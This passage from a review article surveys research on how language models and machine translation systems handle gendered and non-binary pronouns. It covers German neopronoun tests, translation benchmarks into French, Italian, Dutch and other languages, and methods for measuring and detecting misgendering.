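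When an introductory sentence gave the pronoun, the models could also reuse neopronouns. This suggests that the near-zero scores come from missing associations between nouns and pronouns rather than an inability to produce the neopronouns. The German noun is enough to predict *er* or *sie*, but the models had apparently not learned that the star or the De-e ending goes with another pronoun.

Mentioning a second person lowered accuracy for all four pronoun sets. Across all texts with an introduction, with or without a second person, accuracy averaged 66.5% for *er*, 63.2% for *sie*, 66.7% for *xier* and 23.5% for *en*. The first three did not differ significantly, but scores for *xier* varied much more (a spread of 29.5 points, compared with 10.6 for *er*), and with only seven models a test could easily miss a real difference.

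The low score for *en* is surprising because *en* looks simpler than *xier*. Mewes and colleagues first tested whether the nouns caused this by swapping the two neutral noun systems. *En* stayed at 23%, and *xier* fell only to 61%. They suspect the tokens are the cause. German has *-en* at the end of most infinitives and in many other endings, and *ent-* is a common prefix, so the model has learned many uses of *en* that don't refer to a person. *Xier* has no such competing uses. The averaging may also have raised the score for *xier* if the tokenisers split it into more pieces, but not enough for the model to produce *xier* when the text hadn't given it.

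If this explanation is right, Ovalle and colleagues' account needs a small change. Models can handle a short, single-token form badly when the same letters are common elsewhere, and can handle an odd-looking form well even when it is split into several tokens. The explanation remains a hypothesis because Mewes and colleagues didn't train a model with new German tokens.

#### What the models got wrong

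Most errors consisted of repeating the other person's pronoun. The table shows the percentage of each model's errors that were of this kind, depending on how many sentences were about the other person:

| Model | Parameters | Type | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 5 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBERT-base | 110 million | encoder-only | 85.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| GBERT-large | 340 million | encoder-only | 85.6 | 86.7 | 79.0 |
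| mBERT | 178 million | encoder-only | 86.2 | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 270 million | encoder-only | 81.0 | 93.4 | 84.4 |
| SauerkrautLM-8B | 8 billion | decoder-only | 56.9 | 66.0 | 69.8 |
| SauerkrautLM-70B | 70 billion | decoder-only | 75.2 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | decoder-only | 72.4 | 80.0 | 83.6 |

These are shares of the errors, not error rates, so they don't rank the models by accuracy. As in English, the accuracy of decoder-only models kept falling as the text about the other person grew longer, while encoder-only models recovered slightly. The noun *Tierärztin* comes right before the gap and should rule out *xier*, but the models often wrote the owner's pronoun.

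Stereotypes had less influence. The models used the masculine *ihn* too often for hairdressers and chefs, and the feminine *sie* too often for cashiers and brokers, but these patterns differed between grammatical cases and between most models. Mewes and colleagues think the gender of German nouns leaves less room for stereotypes, and cite a Spanish study of job recommendations by Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) with a similar result. This explains why *er* and *sie* did about equally well, whereas "he" did better than "she" in RUFF. Non-binary people benefit less, because the models didn't connect neutral nouns with neutral pronouns when no pronoun was given.

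Rarity remains a problem even for widely accepted pronouns. Brandl and colleagues (2022), cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that language models assigned lower probabilities to text with gender-neutral pronouns in Danish, English and Swedish.

#### How far the German results reach

The strongest models in GRUFF have 70 billion parameters and date from 2024. Mewes and colleagues ran them in a compressed form and left out reasoning models and models with extensive chat training. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable and may well keep two people's pronouns apart in three short sentences. It is harder to predict whether they would choose *xier* after *dier Tierarzt\*in* without having been given that pronoun, because this depends on how often such text occurs in training and on what developers reward.

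GRUFF limits a model to four options. A model writing freely could instead repeat the noun or reword the sentence, as a careful human writer might. Some non-binary Germans use *dey* or no pronoun at all, and GRUFF tests neither. It tests only the choice of pronoun and supplies the right articles and nouns, so it can't show whether a model would write *dier Tierarzt\*in* unprompted or add the right endings to the surrounding words. In Polish or Hebrew, most of the gender choices would be in those endings.

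### Newer models and reasoning models

More recent studies of English include larger models and chatbots. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of the errors inside ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. They used texts in which three explanations predict different pronouns. For example, a text uses "they" for a technician and "she" for a customer, while the stereotypical pronoun for a technician is "he". The model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. It will choose "they" if it has linked the technician to the given pronoun, "she" if it repeats the most recent pronoun, and "he" if it follows the stereotype.

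The researchers ran a model on two such texts, copied part of its internal state from one into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as each explanation predicted. They found all three processes in the models they tested this way. No single process explained the models' choices, but all three together predicted between 91% and 99.5% of them. Repeating the latest pronoun was fairly separate from the other two. The stereotype overlapped with the link to the given pronoun, perhaps because both tie a pronoun to an occupation, so removing the stereotype could also weaken the correct link. Trinley and colleagues left out neopronouns because tokenisers usually split them into pieces.

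*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended MISGENDERED and tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. These did clearly better than the 2023 models with "he", "she" and "they", but were still inconsistent with neopronouns. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) found that Mixtral-8x22B ranked the right form of "xe" first in every text that declared it, but that models were less consistent with "xe" than with other pronouns when they wrote freely.

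Tang and colleagues added a reverse task, in which the model is given a text such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and must classify Alex as male, female or non-binary. Only "non-binary" counts as correct for a neopronoun, and only "female" for "she". Errors can reveal that a model relies on the name and ignores the pronoun. But the task also rewards models for inferring a person's gender from a pronoun, and it has no option for cases where the text doesn't determine the person's gender.

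Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could help them keep track of who uses which pronoun. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) compared six models with versions trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, mostly mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy rose by an average of 31% in relative terms (for example, from 40% to 52%) across six English datasets, three for working out whom a pronoun refers to and three for pronoun fidelity. After this increase, most models were still only slightly above chance on the datasets where Gautam could calculate a chance level.

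Part of the gain came from the models following instructions better. Five of the six original models had not been trained to follow instructions and often gave incomplete or ambiguous answers. The exception, Llama-3.3-70B, improved less at finding whom a pronoun refers to and got worse on MISGENDERED and on RUFF texts about one person. For the Qwen models, ordinary instruction training also raised pronoun fidelity more than the reasoning material did. The study therefore doesn't show that reasoning improves pronoun use in a model that already follows instructions well.

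Gautam also read some of the reasoning. Of 116 answers that became correct in the new versions, 78% followed from steps that looked plausible. One model's reasoning included the claim that it had not seen "ae/aer/aer" often enough in its examples to be sure of it, but the model compared the set with "he" and "him" and correctly chose "aer" as the object. Other models treated neopronouns as typing errors. For a person named Keith who uses "co", one model considered whether the word meant a couple before correctly answering "co". Its reasoning repeatedly referred to Keith as "he", so anyone who could read the reasoning would have seen Keith misgendered.

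## Translation between languages that mark gender differently

The tests in the previous section gave the models a pronoun in the language they had to write. A translation system has to infer the right forms from a text in another language, which may mark gender in fewer places or not at all.

Sometimes the source leaves a person's gender open and the target language requires a choice. English "the engineer" becomes French *l'ingénieur* or *l'ingénieure*, and the system has no information about which form the engineer accepts. Sometimes the source does show how to refer to the person, with "xe" or a singular "they", but the target language has no settled equivalent. Sometimes the source language has no gendered pronouns, as in Turkish, Bengali and Basque, and the system has to translate a word like Turkish *o* as "he", "she" or "they". Translating into English is fairly easy because "they"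 is available, although readers may take it as plural. Translating from Basque into Spanish is harder because Spanish has no neutral form that everyone accepts.

### One French sentence, five agreement decisions

*FairTranslate*, an English–French test by Jourdan and colleagues, includes a sentence about a dietitian. A system has to make many decisions to translate a slightly different version: "This dietitian is known for their patience, and today they arrived early."

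| English | Masculine | Feminine | Inclusive | Plural misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this | *ce* | *cette* | *ce.tte* | |
| dietitian | *diététicien* | *diététicienne* | *diététicien.ne* | |
| known | *reconnu* | *reconnue* | *reconnu.e* | |
| their (patience) | *sa* | *sa* | *sa* | *leur* |
| they | *il* | *elle* | *iel* | *ils* |
| arrived | *est arrivé* | *est arrivée* | *est arrivé.e* | *sont arrivés* |

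Of these words, only the possessive doesn't depend on the dietitian's gender, because *sa* agrees with the feminine noun *patience*. The other five each have three possible forms, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Only three are consistent, and only the inclusive one suits a dietitian who uses *iel*.

The last column shows a different kind of error. If the system takes "they" as plural, it may write *Ce diététicien est reconnu pour sa patience, et aujourd'hui ils sont arrivés en avance*. The French now refers to a male dietitian and to some other people who arrived early, so a reader can't tell that the second half of the sentence is about the dietitian.

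Leaving out the pronoun still leaves a masculine participle in *et est arrivé en avance* ("and arrived early"). A translator who wants to avoid new forms has to change the subject of the sentence, for example to *Cette personne travaille en diététique* ("This person works in dietetics"). Later words such as *elle* and *arrivée* then agree with the feminine noun *personne*, although someone who dislikes *elle* may object to this too.

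### What commercial systems did in 2023

Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, made 164 English sentences by filling short templates, such as "Olivia found ___ ring", with eight sets of pronouns. They used Google Translate, Bing and DeepL to translate the sentences into Danish, French, German and Italian, and used Google Translate and Bing for Farsi as well. Native speakers judged the translations.

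The systems copied about 58% of the longer-established neopronouns, such as "xe" and "ey", into the translation unchanged. When they translated one, the result was a gendered pronoun 56% of the time, so less than a quarter of all these neopronouns became gendered. Copying also caused errors, as when one system turned "Olivia found eir ring" into *Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring*, as if "Eir" were a type of ring.

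The systems handled "they" better. Of the existing singular pronouns in the translations, 65% were neutral. But only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical, so gender was not the systems' only difficulty. All three products have since changed, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

The same researchers also asked people, many of them non-binary or transgender, how software should translate their pronouns. Fewer than 50 took part in the main survey. The most popular answer was a matching pronoun in the target language, but others preferred to avoid pronouns, keep the original one or list several. German speakers who translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" repeated the name, wrote *die Person*, used the neopronoun *dey*, or dropped the pronoun, as in *Liam erhielt eine gute Note und war deshalb froh*.

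Some respondents used a neutral pronoun in English but gave only a gendered one, such as the German *er* ("he"), for their native language. A system that always translated "they" as *dey* would misgender them. Understanding the English correctly may therefore not be enough to choose the right German pronoun. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users choose where possible and otherwise preferring wording that avoids gender.

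### Inclusive French from four language models

*FairTranslate* tests whether language models produce inclusive French. It has 2,418 sentence pairs: 806 sentences about 62 occupations, each in a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. Jourdan and colleagues ran four openly available models with four prompts. The baseline simply asked for a translation. The "moral" prompt told the model that it was free of gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly. The "linguistic" prompt listed forms such as *iel*, *lea* and *un·e*, and the last prompt combined the two. The table shows how many of the 806 inclusive sentences came back with at least one inclusive marker:

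| Prompt | Gemma2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moral | 9 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Linguistic | 29 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Both | 49 | 2 | 42 | 86 |

The best result, 86 sentences, is just under 11%. Some of the failures are unavoidable because five of the 13 English sentences for each occupation contain no clue to gender. For example, "An engineer works at an industrial site" appears three times, once for each French version, with nothing in the English to show which version is counted as correct. The other 496 sentences contain a clue such as "they" or "their". Even if all 86 successes were among these, the rate would be only about 17%.

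The linguistic prompt may also have limited the models' use of inclusive forms. In it, Jourdan and colleagues told the models to use these forms "only if explicitly requested" and otherwise to write the ordinary masculine or feminine. They added the second instruction because the models had started making every sentence neutral. But "they" in a sentence isn't an explicit request, so a model that followed the prompt literally could reasonably have written *il*. Counting markers also misses translations that avoid gender by rewording.

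The count is generous in other ways, because a sentence needs only one inclusive marker to qualify. Llama3.3-70B produced no inclusive occupational nouns with any prompt, so its 86 sentences presumably qualified through an article or a pronoun. A sentence with *iel* could still have called the person by the masculine *ingénieur*. With the extra instructions, this model and Mistral-7B also used feminine occupational nouns less often, so prompts meant to help non-binary people made the translations worse for women.

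Jourdan and colleagues examined 246 sentences containing "they" to see what the models wrote instead of *iel*. Gemma2-2B mostly translated it as a plural, usually *ils*. The fuller prompts helped, but nearly half the translations remained plural, and other models often did worse. A few of the English sentences allow a plural reading, but in most of them the model misread a singular "they" as plural, and teaching it more French neopronouns wouldn't fix that error.

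### Neutral wording in four languages

Neutral wording needs no new forms, so it may be easier for language models to produce. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* with mGeNTE, a collection of European Parliament text. It has 1,500 English sentences with translations for each of Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. The Italian part comes from an earlier test called GeNTE.

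Half of the sentences for each language leave everyone's gender open, and a good translation of these should be neutral. The other half contain a clue such as "he" or "Mrs", and the translation should keep the gender, so a model can't succeed by neutralising everything. For "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law", the original Italian has the masculine *I pensionati*. Professional translators replaced it with *Le persone pensionate* ("retired people") or *Chi percepisce una pensione* ("those who receive a pension"). When three translators neutralised the same 200 sentences, all three produced the same version in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language, so a test that accepted just one neutral version would reject many good translations.

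The researchers prompted five models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, to label each English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly, avoiding masculine generics and new endings. They used GPT-4o to evaluate the translations, after its ratings had matched those of human annotators on 92% of a sample of 1,000.

All five models labelled the sentences well, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94, and they usually translated the gendered ones correctly. They did much worse on the neutral ones, and many produced a neutral translation less than half the time after writing the label "neutral". Qwen 2.5 72B did best overall. Results were weakest for Italian and Greek. The Italian result is harder to explain, because the models were generally poor at Greek but otherwise good at Italian.

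Guidelines on neutral wording helped, especially the larger models. Without the guidelines and the instruction to act as a specialist translator, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than much smaller models. All versions of the prompt included two examples of neutral translation, so a user who pastes in a sentence and asks for Italian would probably get fewer neutral translations than the test produced.

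#### What influenced the labels and the translations

Savoldi and colleagues then looked for the reason that Qwen could label a sentence correctly and still translate it wrongly. They used an attribution method, which estimates how strongly each token of the input influenced a chosen part of the output. For input token *i*, the score is

*s*(*i*) = |**e**ᵢ · ∂*L*/∂**e**ᵢ|.

Here **e**ᵢ is the token's embedding, and *L* is the sum of the model's raw scores for the output tokens in question, before conversion to probabilities. The derivative measures how much *L* would change if the embedding changed slightly. The researchers calculated one set of influence scores for the label and another for the translation. They then counted how often each part of the prompt supplied one of the ten most influential tokens.

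The task definition influenced the label most. In gendered sentences, words such as "he" and "her" also had a strong influence. When the English sentence was neutral, it had little influence. Savoldi and colleagues suspect that the model uses a shortcut, writing "gendered" if it finds a gendered word and "neutral" if it doesn't. This works well in mGeNTE because the researchers had edited sentences about several people so that everyone mentioned needed the same kind of form. It would fail for "The minister thanked the nurse for her speech", where "her" refers to the nurse and leaves the minister's gender open.

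For translations of neutral sentences, the guidelines and the neutral examples mattered more. The label "neutral", which the model had just written, influenced gendered translations about as much as neutral ones, so writing the correct label apparently didn't ensure neutral wording.

This explanation is tentative. The method takes the absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a token made neutral wording more or less likely. It also covers the whole translation, in which only a few words may be marked for gender. The English sentence always had the strongest influence on the translation, so the researchers had to leave it out to compare the other parts of the prompt. They analysed only one model.

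mGeNTE tests how models handle people whose gender the text doesn't specify. Pensioners in general are a different matter from a pensioner who is known to be non-binary and has asked for the Italian schwa. Neutral wording would usually avoid misgendering that pensioner, but it wouldn't use the forms they asked for. Another English–Italian test, Neo-GATE, covers such new endings.

### When the target language has a suitable form

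Translation systems also make these errors with languages that have a settled neutral form, so the lack of one in French and Italian might explain only some of them. Lauscher and colleagues used three commercial systems to translate Danish sentences with the neutral pronoun *hen* into English. The systems wrote "he" in about 72% of cases and never wrote "they", which would have been correct.

Dutch has the neutral pronouns *hen* and *die*. In a paper for the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem examined Dutch subtitles for *Sex Education*, a Netflix series with a non-binary character called Cal. Of 19 instances of "they", the professional subtitles translated 12 as *hen* and four as *die*, and avoided a pronoun in the other three. The commercial system ModernMT, which the researchers ran in April 2025, used the plural *ze* all 19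 times. In a survey, Dutch speakers who saw the subtitles considered the version with *ze* the least suitable of three.

The plural error also occurs in Bengali, whose pronouns don't distinguish between men and women. Daems and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ghosh and Caliskan in which ChatGPT consistently translated the English singular "they" into Bengali as a plural, although an ordinary Bengali singular pronoun would have worked for anyone. The difficulty arose because English uses "they" for both one person and several.

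According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), neuter agreement in Icelandic can show that a person is non-binary, while masculine agreement with a masculine noun is grammatical whatever the person's gender. This makes it risky to borrow a test design from other languages. One multilingual test used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to write pairs of Icelandic translations that differ only in the gender of an occupation, but a masculine noun that the test counts as "male" may be correct for anyone. In an automatic check, 86.75% of the pairs passed, the lowest share of any language in the test, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* argues that the true quality is lower still.

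Friðriksdóttir's *GenderQueer* (2024) has 331 English–Icelandic examples that people wrote for the dataset. For German, *Building Bridges* (Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher, 2024) has 758 examples from real texts but no automatic score. Both are much smaller than mGeNTE, which has 6,000 entries.

### From genderless languages, and into English

In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) tested how 15 systems, including Google Translate, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, translated 1,827 Basque sentences about people's occupations into Spanish and French (one system covered only Spanish). The Basque sentences contain no clue to gender, but all 15 systems favoured masculine forms.

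The researchers compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country, where 96.5% of housekeepers are women. Averaged across the systems, the Spanish translations used the masculine form for roughly 85% of housekeepers, about 24 times the share those figures would predict. The systems also mostly used the masculine for receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems consistently put in the feminine. GPT-5's choices followed the employment figures most closely in Spanish, with a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match.

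A higher correlation is not obviously better for individuals. A system that matched the figures exactly would call 96.5% of housekeepers women, including some who are men or non-binary. Murillo and colleagues acknowledge that they treat gender as binary, and they didn't ask for neutral translations, so their results show only which of two forms the systems choose by default. A non-binary person who accepts neither form is misgendered either way, but one who accepts only the feminine would be misgendered more often than one who accepts only the masculine.

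*MiTTenS* (2024) covers translation in both directions between English and other languages. Each passage for translation into English has only one gendered person, so a program can score the result by searching it for pronouns. In one example, the Polish words for "friend" and "singer" are masculine and the expected English is "My friend is a singer but he is not talented at all". This is a sensible way to test whether a system keeps the gender that the source indicates. But some non-binary Poles may use masculine forms because they have no better option and still prefer "they" in English. For them, the correct translation would use "they" instead of the expected "he".

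To test translation from English into Chinese, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Binary Gender*, wrote 3,116 sentence pairs with adjectives that can be flattering or insulting, such as "cunning", and varied the words for the person. Translations were worse when the sentence mentioned an identity such as "genderqueer" than when it mentioned a man or a woman, and up to 5% of the adjectives became clearly more negative. This could harm non-binary people even if every pronoun were correct. However, Chen and colleagues count lesbian, gay and bisexual people and trans men and women among their "non-binary" groups, so the overall result doesn't describe non-binary people specifically. Part of the drop in quality may also come from rare English words that the models couldn't translate.

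### DeepL, Google Translate and chatbots in 2025 and 2026

The most recent detailed evidence on popular products comes from Lardelli's paper for the same 2026 workshop. Between November 2025 and March 2026, 12 translation students in Padua worked on passages from a German novel, *Schwindel*. One of its characters, Delia, is non-binary and uses the pronouns *dey* and *demm*. For one passage, the students started from a draft by a conventional translation system: ten chose DeepL, one Google Translate and one Reverso. For another passage they used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, with some use of Gemini and Claude. Lardelli classified how the unedited drafts handled each word that referred to Delia or to a mixed group. These were the main results:

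| What the draft did | Translation systems | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Used a feminine form for a non-binary person | 29.2% | 32.9% |
| Used a masculine form for a non-binary person | 11.5% | 0% |
| Left out the subject pronoun | 33.9% | 16.0% |
| Kept the German word | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Used a schwa or an asterisk | 0% | 13.8% |
| Repeated the name or reworded | 0% | 9.3% |

The translation systems misgendered Delia inconsistently. Eleven of the 12 drafts said that Delia had been afraid of heights *fin da quando era bambina* ("since she was a little girl"), but all 12 later made the word *freak* masculine when it referred to Delia. Italian normally leaves out the subject pronoun, so its absence doesn't show any attempt at neutrality. In the sentence about heights, *bambina* marked Delia as feminine even without a pronoun.

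The chatbots often used inclusive forms in Italian, with mixed results. Some wrote *persona che fumava* ("person who smoked") for a German noun with an underscore, which works well. Others added a schwa to *amanti* ("lovers"), a plural that already covers all genders, or combined two inclusive symbols in one word. A few used the made-up pronouns *ley* and *lem*, apparently a cross between Italian *lei* and German *dey*. Short object pronouns caused the most misgendering. Of 75 instances of *demm*, 48 became feminine, as in *la baciò* ("kissed her"). Lardelli suspects that the name Delia and a love scene with a character called Ava led the chatbots towards feminine forms, but the drafts alone aren't enough to confirm this.

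These results don't show that chatbots are inherently more inclusive than DeepL. Eleven of the 12 students had asked the chatbot for inclusive or neutral language, which they couldn't do with the translation systems. The one who asked only for an Italian translation got masculine or feminine forms almost throughout. The figures for translation systems also mostly describe DeepL's output for a single passage, repeated ten times. Most of the students used ChatGPT-4o, which is considerably weaker than the chatbots of late 2026.

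In another workshop paper, Měchura lists Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple as having added features that let users rewrite a translation for a different gender or form of address. The DeepL and Amazon features Měchura cites change formality, such as German *du* and *Sie* (both "you"), not gender. A choice between a masculine and a feminine version doesn't help someone who accepts neither.

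Měchura's tool, Fairslator, looks for places where a translation system had to guess, asks the user what they meant and rewrites the sentence. It handles translations from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and Měchura plans to rebuild it as open-source software for other languages. Someone translating a letter about a colleague can answer such a question or ask the colleague, but a reader of a foreign news report usually can't, because the report may be all they know about the person.

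## How misgendering is measured

Fairslator can prompt its user to choose the right form for a colleague, but a researcher who scores thousands of outputs has to decide beforehand which forms count as correct. Published tests use different criteria for this, so their misgendering rates are often not comparable.

### What counts as a correct form

Some tests give the correct forms in the text itself. MISGENDERED, for example, states that Aamari uses "xe". Others take them from a profile of the person. For *MISGENDERMENDER*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) compiled profiles of 30 trans and non-binary public figures from Wikidata, with Wikipedia as a fallback. They recorded each person's pronouns and inferred the other gendered words from these, so anyone who uses "she" is assumed to accept feminine nouns. That assumption would be wrong for a non-binary actor who uses "she" but dislikes "actress".

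A system can also avoid gendered words. Subramonian and colleagues count a text without any pronoun as correct. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) also accepts "they" for everyone, including a firefighter whom the original text calls "she". Sitaram and colleagues would count calling her "they" as misgendering if the system had access to her pronouns. Kotek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose a different rule for texts in which somebody states a preference.

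People with several pronoun sets are harder to include in tests. Elliot Page's profile in MisgenderMender lists both "he" and "they", so the set *A* of accepted forms contains both. The three English datasets that Subramonian and colleagues compare give each person only one pronoun set. If someone wants others to alternate, a test that accepts both sets could still miss the error, because every sentence would pass in a text that used only "he".

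### Mistakes and assumptions

A gender mistake is an output that contradicts a gender or pronoun stated in the input. A gender assumption is an output that assigns a gender when the input states none. The two rates have different denominators:

mistake rate = outputs that contradict the input ÷ inputs that state a gender or pronoun

assumption rate = outputs that assign a gender ÷ inputs that state none

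In this invented example, two systems each summarise 200 sets of French notes about an employee. Half of the sets specify *iel* and inclusive endings, and the other half don't mention gender.

| Notes | The summary contains | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask for *iel* | the requested forms | 88 | 30 |
| ask for *iel* | no gendered word for the employee | 4 | 16 |
| ask for *iel* | a masculine or feminine form | 6 | 24 |
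| ask for *iel* | something unclear | 2 | 30 |
| no gender stated | no gendered word for the employee | 25 | 90 |
| no gender stated | a masculine or feminine form | 75 | 5 |
| no gender stated | something unclear | 0 | 5 |

System A makes few mistakes (6%) but assumes a gender in 75% of the cases where it has no information. System B makes more mistakes (24%) but assumes a gender in only 5% of those cases. A single pooled rate would be 40.5% for A and 14.5% for B, but this ranking depends on the mix of inputs. If 180 of the 200 notes had specified *iel*, the same behaviour would give 12.9% for A and 22.1% for B.

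An output is unclear if, for example, *il* could refer to the employee or to a colleague. Excluding unclear outputs raises B's mistake rate from 24% to 34% (24 of 70) and hardly changes A's. If every unclear output misgendered the employee, B's rate would be 54%. Reporting only one of these figures hides how much depends on the 30 unclear summaries. B's success count also depends on whether leaving out gendered words is good enough, in which case B succeeds in 46 cases, or the employee wants to see *iel*, in which case it succeeds in 30.

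English "they" makes it hard to tell mistakes from assumptions, because a writer may use it for someone who has asked for it or for someone whose gender is unknown. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) describe the "their" in their test sentences for translation as "ambiguous or non-binary". In their summary of results, Kotek and colleagues count a change from "they" to "she" as an assumption, which they call "gendering", but the change is a mistake if "they" is the person's pronoun.

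### Probabilities against generated text

Many English tests never let the model write anything. Like GRUFF, they put each candidate pronoun into a gap, and the version with the highest average log probability per token counts as the model's answer. That version also has the lowest perplexity, exp(−average), which is the measure some papers report. The alternative is to let the model continue a text and search the result. A common rule looks only at the first pronoun in the continuation:

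*m* = 0 if that pronoun belongs to a set other than the person's, and *m* = 1 otherwise.

A continuation with no pronoun also gets *m* = 1.

Subramonian and colleagues checked whether the two methods agree by converting three datasets from one method to the other. The datasets were MISGENDERED, RUFF (only its texts about one person) and TANGO, which Ovalle and others published in 2023 for testing generated text. For MISGENDERED and RUFF, they cut each text off just before the pronoun gap and let the model continue. In another version, they filled the gap correctly and let the model continue from the end of the text, to see whether it would keep using the pronoun. For TANGO, they cut model-written text so that it contained one pronoun, then replaced that pronoun with a gap. They tested "he", "she", "they" and "xe" on six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, with five continuations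 of 50 tokens for each text.

The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of cases overall and 24.2% of those with "xe". Much of their agreement could be chance, since two unrelated tests that each passed 89% of the texts would also disagree on just under 20%. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For MISGENDERED it ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, so whether a model ranked the right pronoun first barely predicted whether it would use that pronoun in the same text. The results for RUFF were similar. For TANGO the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.76, but there the gaps were made in the model's own sentences, which links the two results.

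#### What people found in the generated texts

Two of the researchers then read 2,400 continuations from MISGENDERED and RUFF. They both labelled a sample of 200 and agreed on the pronouns 96% of the time. The automatic rule often did worse. It missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text and counted pronouns that referred to somebody else as misgendering.

Many continuations contained no pronoun and repeated the name or occupation instead. Llama-70B did this especially often for people who use "xe", although it used the other pronouns correctly. Under the automatic rule, a model that never writes "xe" can therefore get a perfect score for "xe". Some models added gendered nouns, for instance calling Elizabeth "a girl" after a text had given Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him". Whether such a noun misgenders him depends on what he accepts, but a search for pronouns can't detect it. The models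 also tended to give everyone in a scene the same pronouns. For example, if a programmer used "xe", the programmer's boss did too.

Subramonian and colleagues conclude that a test should match the intended use, so a chatbot should be tested on the text it generates, and software that ranks existing sentences should be tested on the probabilities it assigns to them. They didn't test LLM judges, and all their texts were in English.

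### Finding misgendering with word lists and language models

The simplest detector is a word list. Let *D* be the gendered words that don't suit a person, together with their deadname (a former name they no longer use), and let *W*(*t*) be the words in text *t*. The detector flags the text if

*W*(*t*) ∩ *D* ≠ ∅,

that is, if any unsuitable word occurs anywhere in it. MisgenderMender shows how well this works on real text. It has 3,790 English posts, comments and model-written sentences about the 30 public figures. Three paid annotators labelled each one, after an earlier round that Hossain and colleagues discarded because annotators had attached pronouns to the wrong people. In the table, precision is the percentage of alarms that are right, and recall is the percentage of misgendering texts that the detector flags.

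| Source | Texts | Share with misgendering | Word list: precision / recall | GPT-4: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X | 1,199 | 6.8% | 22.7 / 96.3 | 53.5 / 75.3 |
| YouTube comments | 1,559 | 22.0% | 59.2 / 93.9 | 80.5 / 90.6 |
| Model-written sentences | 1,032 | 25.5% | 31.6 / 90.5 | 42.7 / 80.6 |

The word list catches nearly all misgendering, but more than three quarters of the posts it flags on X are false positives, often because "she" in a post about Ezra Miller refers to someone else. GPT-4, which received the person's profile and worked examples, had higher precision but still misjudged quotations, questions and statements about the past. For example, it flagged a post asking whether Buck Angel, a trans man, should use the women's changing room. A commercial toxicity filter flagged none of the misgendering in the model-written sentences, which were polite.

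Accuracy, the share of all texts labelled correctly, would be a misleading summary. A detector that never flags anything labels 93.2% of the posts on X correctly, and GPT-4 labels 93.9% correctly. On the model-written sentences, flagging nothing scores 74.5% and GPT-4 scores 67.5%. GPT-4 and the other detectors are now old, but accuracy is misleading for any detector when the error it looks for is rare.

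Hossain and colleagues also surveyed 33 trans, non-binary and other gender-diverse people in the United States. More than three quarters wanted software to detect misgendering. About two thirds wanted automatic correction of AI-written text, but only half wanted it on social media. Some feared that a database of people's preferred forms could help others target those people. When GPT-4 edited the misgendering sentences, it fixed 97% of them and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%. MisgenderMender includes no neopronouns, so neither figure covers people who use them.

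### Longer texts

Most of the tests above use one or two sentences, while people ask chatbots to rewrite or summarise whole messages. ProText has 640 English texts averaging 66 words. A hundred native speakers in Ireland, India and the United States wrote them, some with slang, sarcasm or typing errors. Each text refers to its main person by a name, occupation, title or kinship term, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. The score comes from comparing each original text with the model's rewrite.

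In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite texts as journalism and as humour, and scored the results with a language model and manual checks. When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced a gendered one. The added pronouns followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse, and were more often "he" when the noun suggested neither gender. Titles and kinship terms caused the most errors. In a text about a Mrs. Thompson who goes by "they", GPT-4o switched to "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" inside a quotation.

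The longer texts also revealed errors about people other than the main person. A message in which Eli Thompson cooks for "the husband" became a story about "her husband". The unnamed writer of a complaint about a park warden became a hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. A new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, whom the text calls "they", became a family, "the Jacksons". Kotek and colleagues left these cases, 2.2% of the data, out of their main rates.

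ProText contains no texts that combine, say, "mom" with "he", because the writers found these combinations confusing. However, some trans and non-binary parents use them.

### Why standard translation scores can reward gender errors

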